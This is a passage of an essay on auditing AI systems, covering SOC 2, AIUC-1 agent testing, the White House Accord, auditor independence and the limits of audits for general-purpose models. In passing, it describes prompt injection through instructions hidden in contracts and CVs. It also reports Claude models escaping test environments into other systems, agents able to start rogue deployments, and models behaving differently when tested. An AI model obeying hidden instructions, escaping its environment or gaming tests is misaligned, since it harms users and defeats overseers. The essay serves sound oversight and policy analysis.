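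A SOC 2 report can cover these subjects if the vendor makes commitments about them and includes the related controls in the examination. KPMG lists data quality, model reliability, bias and explainability among the AI risks that a SOC report may have to consider. A vendor can also buy a "SOC 2+" examination, in which the auditor applies additional criteria alongside the usual ones. None of this is required, and a vendor whose model performs badly has an incentive to settle for the default report.

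Some accounting firms sell a separate service for aspects of a model that a SOC 2 report does not cover. Sensiba, for example, advertises *AI Accuracy*, which uses agreed-upon procedures to cover a model's accuracy, performance and fairness. A customer may learn more about the model from these procedures than from a SOC 2 report, but the firm does not express an opinion.

### The 2026 draft criteria

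The SOC 2 criteria in force were written before chatbots became common business tools. As of August 2026, the security consultancy Tevora (2026) listed them as the 2017 Trust Services Criteria, with points of focus from 2022, and the 2018 description criteria, with guidance from 2022.

In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft that would reorganise the Trust Services Criteria, merging some, deleting others and adding requirements. According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), the new points of focus cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation (tricking a model with text in its input), data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, management of training data and the risks of automated decisions. Comments are open until January 15, 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, it will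 apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, though auditors may adopt it earlier.

A point of focus describes an important characteristic of a criterion to help management design controls and the auditor judge them, but it is not a requirement. The existing criteria state that using them "does not require an assessment of whether each point of focus is addressed", and management may adapt a point or replace it with something that better suits its circumstances. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* gives the test as whether the controls materially meet the criterion.

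For example, a criterion might require the vendor to identify risks to its objectives, with points of focus on prompt manipulation and data poisoning. The contract vendor trains no models, so it could reasonably leave data poisoning to the developer. Prompt manipulation would be harder to ignore, because the vendor's assistant reads documents written by the other side in a negotiation, and someone could hide an instruction in a contract telling the assistant to report no risky clauses. If the vendor had never considered this, the auditor might well conclude that it had failed the criterion itself. The auditor could have reached the same conclusion without the point of focus, because the criterion already required the vendor to identify its risks.

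The additions will therefore work mainly through auditors' habit of building checklists from points of focus. Vendors prepare for those checklists, and a vendor with no answer on model monitoring will have to explain why. The AICPA also used this method in 2022, when it revised points of focus and guidance on technological threats but left the criteria unchanged, according to EY (2022). The method is flexible, which helps because a criterion that required every vendor to guard its training data would make no sense for a vendor that has none. But it also means that two reports under the same criteria can treat AI very differently. A reader can't assume that a clean opinion in 2028 means someone examined the model monitoring, and will still have to look for it in the list of tests.

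A second draft followed in November and would update the criteria for the system description, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026). This proposal is less conspicuous than the first, but it could matter as much to customers of AI vendors. A law firm can ask sensible questions if the description states which developer's model the assistant uses, whether the vendor can switch models without notice and where the contract text goes, even if the auditor tested none of these details. If the description refers only to "third-party processing services", the firm may not realise that there is a chain of suppliers to investigate.

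### Adding tests of the agent

A SOC 2 auditor tests a vendor's controls, but AI customers also want the product itself tested. On October 19, 2026, the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) explains that the offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy's *Audit & assurance* page says the full launch is expected in early 2027.

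The AIUC-1 standard covers six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes a four-step assessment that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards, then helps the vendor close them. It then attacks the agent as an adversary would, looking for invented facts, successful prompt manipulation, leaked data, unsafe use of tools and harmful output. Finally, an auditor weighs the evidence and decides whether the vendor conforms to the standard. Sigman works for Schellman, a firm that performs these audits.

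For the contract assistant, the third step supplies much of what SOC 2 lacks. A tester could upload a contract with a hidden instruction and see whether the assistant obeys it. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security in cloud computing, describes this testing as quarterly red-teaming. Quarterly testing improves on an annual report, but a vendor that updates its agent every three weeks will release about four versions between tests.

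AIUC writes the standard, helps the vendor meet it and then runs the tests. A separate auditor makes the final decision but relies on test results from AIUC, which has just helped to repair the system. Under ISAE 3000, this would count as a possible threat to an expert's objectivity. AIUC also accredits the auditors. Its standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor has much freedom to choose what to submit.

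KPMG names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the AI companies that already hold the certificate, and has had one of its own AI systems certified. It is also joining a consortium of more than 250 corporate security leaders who help to shape the standard. This support will make customers more likely to recognise the certificate, but it does not show how many faults the tests find. To show that, AIUC would have to publish how often certified agents later failed.

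The word "certification" is also misleading, because a certificate gives a yes or no, while much of the value of a SOC 2 report lies in its description, tests and exceptions. In April, Pawlicki stressed that SOC 2 is not a certification, but six months later the AICPA's own magazine described the joint offering as an "assurance certification". A customer offered both a SOC 2 report and agent test results should check whether the accountant's opinion covers those tests or the vendor has merely supplied the two documents together.

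Providers can display such results in STAR, the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry of cloud providers' security assessments, which STAR for AI extends to AI services. A provider already in the registry that holds an AIUC-1 certificate can now add an AIUC-1 "trustmark" to its listing. The alliance says this makes it easier to assess whether a provider's agents are trustworthy, but it is promoting its own scheme. STAR listings can rest on a provider's own answers to a questionnaire or on an outside assessment, so a customer needs to open the entry to see which. The trustmark shows the customer that a certificate exists, but it doesn't replace the test results.

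### "Fast and easy" reports

All of this assumes that the accountant did the work. In 2026 the profession warned repeatedly that some had not.

The warnings concern companies that sell software for SOC 2 examinations. The software can connect to a vendor's systems and collect evidence automatically, which saves the vendor from sending dozens of screenshots. Nobody objects to this automation. But the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* reported in February that some of the dozens of software companies promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours and refer their customers to networks of accounting firms, often small ones. Some of the marketing alludes to thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien of Schellman described sets of reports that were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo".

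Pawlicki went further in April, saying the biggest problem was software companies that allegedly promised clean opinions and drafted boilerplate reports, which a CPA then signed without performing an examination. Such a report is worthless as evidence, however well it describes the controls. Its opinion is also decided before any examination, when it should be based on one.

Business terms can cause a milder form of the same fault. When a small accounting firm gets most of its clients from one software company, that company can press the firm to finish quickly and find few problems. KPMG, citing an April article on ethics, names undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats to independence in these arrangements. Contracts can also give the software company control over an examination's scope, timing, fees or evidence, which Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure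 As Vendor Risk Grows* lists among the AICPA's concerns.

In May the AICPA sent an alert to its peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. If a firm does not design its examinations around each client's risks, and its reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the examinations fail professional standards and count as "nonconforming", according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. According to the alert, reading a single file is often not enough. A reviewer who sees signs of trouble, such as implausibly short timelines, may respond by selecting about five examinations by different partners and comparing them with one another and with the previous year's reports. AICPA staff planned to start contacting the leaders of such reviews on June 1.

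Comparing files is the right method, because a copied report can look good on its own. Five files should be plenty for a firm that copies nearly everything, but they are less reliable for a firm that copies only for the clients that pay the least. If 30% of a firm's reports came from one template, a random sample of five would include two or more of them only 47% of the time. Reviewers can improve those odds by choosing the examinations that took the fewest days.

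It is unclear how common the problem is. Pawlicki referred to media attention around allegations of fraud, but named no company and said that most service providers and CPA firms do the right thing. The February article quotes accountants who compete with the cheap providers and would gain if customers avoided them. The software companies reply that they have made SOC 2 more accessible and efficient, which is probably true for many small vendors. Independent evidence is scarce. The University of Waterloo panel described academic research on SOC 2 as rare, and suggested that future studies examine "fake reports" and security incidents at companies with SOC 2 reports.

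Customers can still spot the most obviously deficient reports. The Journal of Accountancy suggests checking the accounting firm's size, experience and peer review results, and whether the report fits the system it describes. It also warns about reports that rely too heavily on inquiry. Checking the fit is unusually easy with AI vendors. If the report on the contract assistant describes servers, passwords and backups but never mentions a model or the developer that supplies it, whoever wrote the description probably did not examine the product.

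## Who may sign an AI audit and who checks the auditor

State regulators can take away the licence of an accountant who signs a SOC 2 report without examining anything. Most people who call themselves AI auditors don't have a licence, so they can't be penalised this way.

### What stands behind a financial opinion

US states license certified public accountants, who must have a university-level education, pass a national exam and gain supervised experience. Only licensed firms can sign opinions on company accounts.

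Independence rules bar auditors from owning shares in a client, charging a fee that depends on the result, or keeping the books they will later audit. At American public companies, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, and the partner in charge must step down from the audit after five years. Under the international ethics code for accountants, a firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed company for two years running must consider having an outside accountant review the audit, and after five such years it must normally resign.

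The international standard ISQM 1 requires a firm to have an internal system for managing quality. The firm must set goals, identify what could stop it from meeting them and evaluate the system at least once a year. On audits of listed companies, someone who took no part in the work reviews the main judgements before the firm signs the report.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of newly issued shares can also recover losses from the auditor if the audited accounts in the offering documents were materially wrong, unless the auditor proves that it investigated reasonably. Other outsiders have a weaker claim. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an auditor for negligence, because an unknown number of people might rely on one set of accounts. Some states have since relaxed that rule, but a job applicant rejected by a hiring model would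 probably struggle to sue the model's auditor anywhere if they had never seen the audit report.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron collapsed, to oversee the firms that audit public companies. Every year it inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors review the files of selected audits, and it can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies.

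In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024, the PCAOB concluded that the firm had signed without enough evidence to support its opinion. For the four largest American firms, the rates were 26% and 20%. These figures overstate how common the problem is, since inspectors pick many of the riskier audits. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, the four largest firms are the best-resourced in the profession, and they work with criteria established decades ago.

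Firms have also cheated on inspections. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 after the SEC found that the firm's staff had used stolen lists of audits due for inspection to revise the audit files beforehand. An AI developer that sees the test questions in advance has the same advantage.

Little of this covers AI work automatically. The PCAOB inspects audits of public companies and of securities brokers and dealers, so its inspectors would not normally review a large accounting firm's audit of an AI model. The firm would still be licensed, bound by ethics rules and subject to peer review by other accountants. A specialist evaluator follows rules it sets for itself or accepts by contract. If it uses ISAE 3000, those rules must be as demanding as the accountants' own, but no inspector routinely checks that they are. Nobody publishes a deficiency rate for AI audits, so buyers cannot tell how often these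 audits are deficient.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document that includes a page of signatures. It commits each company to four layers of checks:

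- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as it should, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent external "auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether they work; and
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Public companies arrange their financial controls similarly, with internal auditors, external auditors and an audit committee. But the accord does not define an auditor or independence, and it sets no criteria or level of assurance (webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces its wording almost in full). A two-week review by one of the company's former consultants might therefore satisfy it as well as a year's examination by a licensed firm.

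The external auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. One company's control that blocks a model from leaving its test environment and another's that only logs the attempt for an engineer to read later could both be operating as intended.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced some after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. (Elon Musk signed the accord, and the new list of companies names SpaceX where the September one had xAI.) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls,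 and it will aim for its board committee to meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the committees could meet before any auditor has reported a finding.

ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to judge the criteria before accepting the engagement, but under these deadlines the companies are to hire the auditor a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could sign a preliminary contract in December and accept the assurance engagement only once the standards exist. If it helps write them in January, it will later be checking its own work.

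The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying that the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The September text describes a different job. Someone who monitors a model day to day on the company's behalf is part of the company's controls and should not sign an opinion on whether those controls work. The White House's wording may just be loose, in which case the contracts will have to specify what the auditor does.

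Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no mechanism to enforce the companies' commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start".

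None of the six companies appears to have named an auditor under the accord by December 6. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk report since September, but it does not describe this as an accord appointment in its published list of recent work.

### The competition for the work

Most of those proposing rules for AI auditors would benefit from them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not establish who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent quality reviews. Desai also runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would easily meet most of these requirements. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary from another audit firm, A-LIGN, makes the commercial motive explicit.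 It argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The trade in copied SOC 2 reports shows that this motive doesn't make the argument wrong.

In July 2025, CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* announced a joint paper with the AICPA and described accountants as "uniquely positioned" to provide AI assurance because they belong to a regulated profession with established standards. Both bodies represent the people who would get the work. The announcement also acknowledges that many firms are still only exploring AI assurance. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, the joint paper admits that suitable criteria are lacking, that evidence may lose its relevance as systems change, and that accountants may need to bring in data scientists or AI engineers.

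Another camp wants specialists in AI models to do the auditing. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and later the proposal for AI Assurance Levels, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to campaign for independent audits of frontier models. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted. Its funders include employees of leading AI companies and the insurer AIUC. Brundage expects insurers to require developers to be audited as a condition of cover, which would benefit AIUC because it already has an audit standard.

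Specialists have also drafted independence rules. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum, covers evaluators who work inside a developer. It was published 11 days before the accord, and more than 100 people signed it, including Brundage and a co-founder of AIUC. Under the letter's conditions, these evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, do other significant business with them or accept payment that depends on their findings. Most of these conditions are similar to accountants' independence rules, but the letter goes further on access and retaliation. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, protection from vindictive lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

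The funding condition is the hardest to meet because there are so few clients. If a specialist firm audited all six signatories of the accord for equal fees and had no other income, each would supply about 17% of its revenue, above the accountants' 15% limit. If it had only two clients, losing either would halve its revenue. A large accounting firm would lose little of its revenue if it lost an AI audit, but it may earn much more from the same developer for tax advice or consulting. Both problems would be smaller if developers paid into a common fund and someone else chose the auditor.

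Brown, whose firm also certifies AI auditors, would leave independence to the assurance profession's existing rules. That is reasonable for share ownership and contingent fees, but the rules are much less useful when a client can cut off an evaluator's access to the model. For a specialist, losing access may be a worse threat than losing the fee.

### Virginia's study

Virginia may be the first state to work out who should qualify to audit AI. Its legislature told the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether the state could set up a framework for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess AI models or applications. Brown reports that the commission must consider whether metrics for risk exist, what standards exist for reducing risk, how people currently test whether risk-reduction measures work, and what other states do. The commission's report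 was due on November 1, 2026.

Brown says these questions match the structure of ISAE 3000 almost one for one. They match well on criteria and evidence, but none of the four topics covers who is competent to verify or what makes a verifier independent. A framework that settled only the metrics would leave the same gap as the accord. Several other states are discussing similar proposals and could adopt Virginia's answer.

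### Accountants know assurance, evaluators know models

Suppose one of the six companies claims that in the first half of 2027 its controls kept every model under test from reaching the internet. Customers have reason to ask about this because, according to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents.

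An accountant would get a list of all the test environments, reconcile it with the cloud provider's bills, check who could change the network settings and read the log of exceptions. An evaluator would put a capable model in one of the environments and see whether it could get out. The accountant might wrongly sign a clean report after approving a firewall whose settings nobody had touched, without realising that it let models download software from outside, which gave them a way out. The evaluator might wrongly sign one after the model failed to get out of 37 environments, without learning that the company had left three others off the list.

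Almost everyone in the dispute recommends some version of the obvious remedy, a joint team, but that doesn't settle who signs. An accountant who signs also answers for the experts' work, which is reasonable when the accountant understands enough to challenge them. A good accountant probably could on the internet claim. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that AI agents inside developers "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments". It is much harder to see how an accountant could challenge the experts on a finding like this, because nearly all the difficulty is technical. An accountant who signed it would mostly be adding a licensed signature to someone else's judgement.

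Accountants should therefore lead on claims about controls and records, and evaluators on claims about what a model can do. Individual evaluators may find it easier to learn assurance than accountants would to learn evaluation. Brown calls assurance skills well understood and teachable, but nobody has yet worked out how to combine them with the ability to judge a model's behaviour. To support some of this work, the British government committed £11 million to an AI assurance innovation fund in September 2025 and convened a group to lay the foundations for a profession, including a code of ethics and a skills framework. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants that profession to be "plural rather than in the hands of a few consultancies".

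Training in assurance would not give evaluators an inspector, and the open letter relies on publication instead. Under its proposal, evaluators would publish their methods, findings and evidence so that other experts could spot mistakes. They could redact material only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as security. This is an advantage over financial auditing, where the files stay confidential and readers have to trust the inspectors. METR says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more editorial independence for its risk report than external evaluators had in earlier engagements. But publication does not work as a check when the important evidence is secret, as much of it was in METR's autumn work at Anthropic.

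For those cases, someone outside the developer and the auditor needs permission to read the whole audit file. This could be a government body or a panel of rival evaluators bound by confidentiality. With six companies and perhaps one audit each a year, the inspectors could read every file, which the PCAOB cannot do for thousands of public companies.

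## Where the comparison fails for general-purpose models

Better criteria, larger samples and regular inspections would improve most AI audits, but some differences from financial audits would remain because a general-purpose model is a different kind of thing from a set of accounts. Brown, who defends the comparison with financial audits, calls it only "okay" and concedes that the assurance framework developed around subjects that are generally deterministic.

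### No complete list of uses

An auditor can list every item in Dephta's accounts, so they know which ones they haven't tested. Accounts can also omit things, such as a lawsuit that management hasn't disclosed. But auditors know the usual kinds of omission, and a lawyer, bank or supplier generally has some record of the missing item.

Nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose model. This affects planning as well as sampling, because a model's worst failure may be in a use nobody has thought of yet.

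Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor examine the developer as a whole. A developer has a finite number of staff, data centres, training runs and releases, so the auditor can list them. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component, such as the public product, and draws conclusions about the whole company.

Auditing the organisation gives the audit a clear boundary again, but the auditor is then examining the developer's procedures rather than the model's behaviour. The auditor can establish that the developer ran every promised test and that the right committee approved the release, but the model may still have a dangerous use that nobody on the committee considered. Such an audit is therefore much more informative for a regulator that wants to know whether the developer is careful than for a hospital that wants to know how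 the model handles its patients.

Auditing a single deployment comes closer to answering the hospital's question. Lam and colleagues limit each audit to one system and one set of requirements, which they say makes audits easier to compare. If a CV-screening product runs on a general-purpose model but accepts only CVs and returns only a score, its auditor can largely ignore the model's chemistry capabilities. Lam and colleagues concede that such an audit depends on how well lawmakers drafted the requirements. If the scope is too broad, the audit may change nothing, and if it is too restrictive, the auditor may just work through a checklist.

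The software around the model also has to enforce the boundary. An applicant might hide instructions in a CV, so the auditor needs evidence that the product prevents other uses. This is again an open-ended security question, though a much smaller one when the product can return only a number from 0 to 100. A customer-service chatbot that reads and writes free text has hardly any boundary to test. Audits of deployments also do not amount to an audit of the model, because clean opinions on 500 products would not support a conclusion about another product or about direct use of the model.

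### No double entry

Bookkeepers record every transaction twice. If Dephta buys timber for 10,000 on credit, its stock rises by 10,000 and so does its debt to suppliers. An employee who invents a sale has to invent a customer's debt as well, and that debt will stay unpaid until someone asks about it. An auditor who tests customers' debts therefore also gets evidence about sales.

Nothing forces a model's behaviours to agree with one another in this way. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models whether to invest in a startup, and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more than founders with white American names. A year later that advantage had vanished, but founders from elite universities kept about four-fifths of theirs. An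 auditor who had rechecked only the university effect would have had no hint of the other change. (The evidence for a change in the overall pattern is strong, but no single effect passed the strictest test, which allowed for the small number of names.)

A bias can also move to a different part of the decision. Facchini compared a DeepSeek model with its successor and found that, among founders who received money, the elite founders' advantage fell from about €30,400 to €9,400. But the gap in how often the models invested grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. When rejected founders were counted as receiving zero, the total advantage more than doubled. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have had no balancing entry to reveal the shift.

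Double entry is a limited check, however. Dephta's books balanced despite the three errors its auditors found. The clerk's mistake, for example, lowered the value of the stock and the profit by the same amount.

AI auditors can also do some reconciliations of their own, such as compute accounting, which compares a developer's total computing capacity with the uses it has disclosed. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips running for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and its records account for only 21.2 million. The missing 400,000 would be enough to run 1,000 chips for almost 17 days, so the auditor should ask whether there was an undisclosed training run. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically difficult and expect auditors at lower assurance levels to take claims about computing on trust. Compute accounting also shows only how the developer used its chips, not how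 the resulting model behaves.

An auditor can impose a consistency rule on a model's behaviour, such as requiring the same score for two CVs that differ only in the name. Different scores are good evidence of a fault, but matching scores support no conclusion about the model's other behaviours. In a financial audit, by contrast, a real customer's payment helps to confirm both the debt and the sale.

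### Claims about the future

A financial audit covers a period that has ended. Accounts do contain some predictions, such as whether Dephta's customers would pay their overdue bills, but the auditors could wait a few weeks and check the bank receipts. The claim that a model will not enable a catastrophe is also a prediction, but there is no date by which it can be settled.

Auditors have a standard for predictions in company finances, ISAE 3400. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *The Examination of Prospective Financial Information* (2020), a national edition, distinguishes forecasts from projections. A forecast uses assumptions that management expects to hold. A projection includes hypothetical ones, for example about how a start-up would do if it opened ten shops. For a forecast, the auditor reports on three matters:

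- On the assumptions, the auditor normally gives only what the standard calls moderate assurance, in the "nothing has come to our attention" form. Positive assurance is possible if the evidence is good enough.
- On the calculation, the auditor gives a positive opinion that management properly prepared the forecast from its assumptions.
- On the outcome, the auditor gives no opinion and warns that actual results will probably differ.

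The Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, permits only limited assurance on the assumptions. ISAE 3400 does not apply to AI safety, so an auditor would have to work under ISAE 3000 and borrow the method from ISAE 3400.

Suppose a developer forecasts that in the first quarter of 2027 its model will not enable a biological attack that kills thousands. It expects 200 serious attempts to get the model's help and assumes that its safeguards stop all but 1 in 1,000. It also assumes that 1 in 100 of those who get help would carry out an attack. The expected number of attacks is 200 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.002, or a chance of about 1 in 500.

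The auditor can check the multiplication. ISAE 3400 also requires internal consistency, so the developer could not assume 200 attempts in this calculation and 2,000 in the budget for the team that investigates them. Past records and safeguard tests give some support to the first two assumptions, though less if the model can detect that it is being tested. There is very little evidence for the third assumption.

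The answer is also extremely sensitive to the second assumption. If someone posts a trick online that beats the safeguards one time in ten, the expected number of attacks rises from 0.002 to 0.2. The developer would have to disclose this sensitivity. If it didn't, the auditor would have to give a qualified or adverse opinion or withdraw. Auditors don't need supporting evidence for hypothetical assumptions, so the developer might label "nobody finds a new trick" as one. But an auditor must turn down work that relies on clearly unrealistic assumptions, and this one is unrealistic.

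If the forecast got through all this, the conclusion might read:

> We found nothing to suggest that the assumptions in Note 4 are an unreasonable basis for the forecast. In our opinion, the developer calculated the forecast correctly from those assumptions. We express no opinion on whether an attack will occur.

This report is honest but omits what its readers most want to know. An investor can usually tolerate a profit forecast that turns out 10% too high, but for a general-purpose model, the standard warning that results may differ would cover outcomes in which thousands of people die.

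The developer's forecasting record would not help much either. ISAE 3400 suggests that auditors consider how accurate earlier forecasts were, and a company that forecasts its profit can check the forecast against the result every year. Five years without a catastrophe would rule out, at 95% confidence, only annual risks above about 45%, and the models in those years were probably weaker. The developer could also forecast more frequent events, such as the number of serious attempts and the share that get past its filters. The auditor could compare these forecasts with the results each quarter to learn whether the developer forecasts well. Short forecast periods would also fit ISAE 3400, which suggests weeks or months for a new product but allows much longer for a company that only owns a building on a long lease.

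Defenders of the comparison can reply that financial auditors don't make predictions either. A bank reads last year's figures and judges for itself whether Dephta will repay the loan. An AI auditor could likewise report how the safeguards worked last quarter and leave the prediction to the reader. This is a good reply when the next quarter will resemble the last, but that is much less certain for a model than for a furniture company like Dephta.

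### What an update does to an opinion

Suppose the auditor of the tax assistant signs a clean opinion on April 15 that version 3.1 scored 89% on the tax-law test in March. On May 4 the vendor replaces version 3.1 with version 3.2. The opinion is still correct about March, but it covers a version the vendor no longer sells. A customer who finds the opinion on the vendor's website in June may well think it applies to version 3.2.

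A claim about a process stays useful for longer. If the auditor had reported that the vendor held back every version that scored below 85%, the customer would have some reason to expect that version 3.2 had passed too. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) similarly separates historical measurements from conclusions about the present. In its sample of 40 publications, the newest model named in each was typically about nine months old at publication. According to the study, though, age alone does not make a finding obsolete.

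Facchini's experiment shows how quickly a model can change or become unavailable after an audit. A year after Facchini tested four models in September 2025, the providers had retired two, and the hosting platform had withdrawn a third from the service used in the test. Only GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name, which included a date meant to identify a fixed version, but its pattern of biases had changed. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had changed how it ran the model or had replaced it. By comparison, New York accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

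Some findings did last. The models favoured founders from elite universities in all 16 runs, across five providers, so Facchini recommends auditing whole classes of models. That could work well for warnings, because a fault shared by many models will probably appear in the next one. It is less useful for clean opinions, since the absence of a fault in one model is weak evidence about its successor.

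An expiry date is the simplest remedy, and a customer can check it without the vendor's help, but it is hard to decide how long an opinion should last. When Facchini retested six models after only five weeks, three showed no clear change, one had clearly changed, one may have changed, and the provider had replaced the last. If a product gets a new version every three weeks, a 90-day opinion could stay in force for more than two months after the version it covers has been replaced.

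Another option is for the opinion to lapse when something important changes. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) generally preferred updating their risk models after such changes to updating them only on a fixed schedule. Possible triggers included a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack and the failure of a core assumption. An audit opinion on an AI model would also need outside triggers like these, because a trick posted online can make an unchanged model unsafe.

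Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should count. Suppose a vendor must report any update that lowers accuracy by at least two points. Five updates that each lower it by one point would go unreported, even though accuracy would fall by five points in total. The vendor should therefore compare each new version with the version the auditor examined, not with the previous version.

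Customers who rent a model also depend on its provider to tell them about changes. Facchini read the documentation and contracts of six companies and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. The notice they promised before retiring a model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral had each given three months instead of the promised six. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, which an auditor who looked only at the model's answers would not see. Facchini wants every answer to carry a record of the version that produced it, which would be an easy fix for this part of the problem.

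Continuous auditing, in which software repeats the checks automatically, would catch some undeclared changes. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to financial auditing and described the methods for AI as immature at the time. It draws on two industrial projects, one on environmental permits and one on health data, in which auditors wanted to know, for example, whether the system had checked a patient's consent and which software libraries an analysis had used. Software can check such facts in logs, but checking a model's behaviour requires repeated tests.

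Those tests are fairly imprecise. Suppose the auditor checks the tax assistant with 100 questions each week and raises an alarm at 11 or more wrong answers. If the assistant's true accuracy fell from 94% to 89%, slightly more than half of the weekly checks would raise an alarm, so the auditor would usually notice within two or three weeks. The same rule would cause about two false alarms a year if accuracy hadn't changed. A failure that occurs once in a million answers would almost never show up. Quarterly retests, like those in the AICPA's joint offering, are more thorough but leave versions released between them untested.

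The best arrangement is probably for the opinion to name the version and settings and to lapse on a fixed date, after a material change or after a confirmed alarm, whichever comes first. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public tracker of each company's recent audit conclusions, so that customers could see whether an opinion is still in force. But if an audit takes six weeks and the vendor updates its product every three weeks, no opinion on the model's behaviour would ever be current, and the vendor could offer only an opinion on its process for testing new versions.

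### Emissions and internal controls as precedents

Defenders of the comparison point out that auditors have extended their methods to unfamiliar subjects before, such as greenhouse-gas statements. Those statements got their own assurance standard, ISAE 3410, which the IAASB (2025) is replacing with a general sustainability standard, ISSA 5000, for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. The new standard also covers forward-looking information (IAASB, *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet*, 2025).

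An emissions statement resembles a narrow AI measurement because both involve scientific uncertainty and neither has double entry, although an auditor can compare reported emissions with fuel bills. But emissions can be added up in a common unit, since accepted factors convert methane into its equivalent in carbon dioxide, and there is no such unit for AI errors. The statement also covers a period that has ended, whereas a claim that a model is generally safe has to hold for future use. A boiler emits the same amount whether or not an auditor is watching, but a model may behave differently when tested, and some users deliberately look for prompts that make it fail. The precedent therefore supports audits of measured error rates much better than audits of general safety.

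Reports on internal controls come closer to an audit of an AI developer. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Audit and Assurance Practice Guide 3* (2022) explains how to apply ISAE 3000 to a company's statement on risk management and internal control. Auditors report on a company's controls even though nobody can list every way those controls might fail. The IAASB's *2021 Handbook Volume 2* notes that several frameworks can serve as established criteria. An auditor could examine a developer's release procedure in much the same way.

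The main difference is how people find out that controls have failed. A material error in a company's accounts is evidence that its controls over those accounts did not work, and the yearly audit looks for such errors. A developer that recorded no serious incidents last year may have had good controls, but it may also have been lucky or had incidents that nobody noticed.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways, and Anthropic's risk report has a similar structure.

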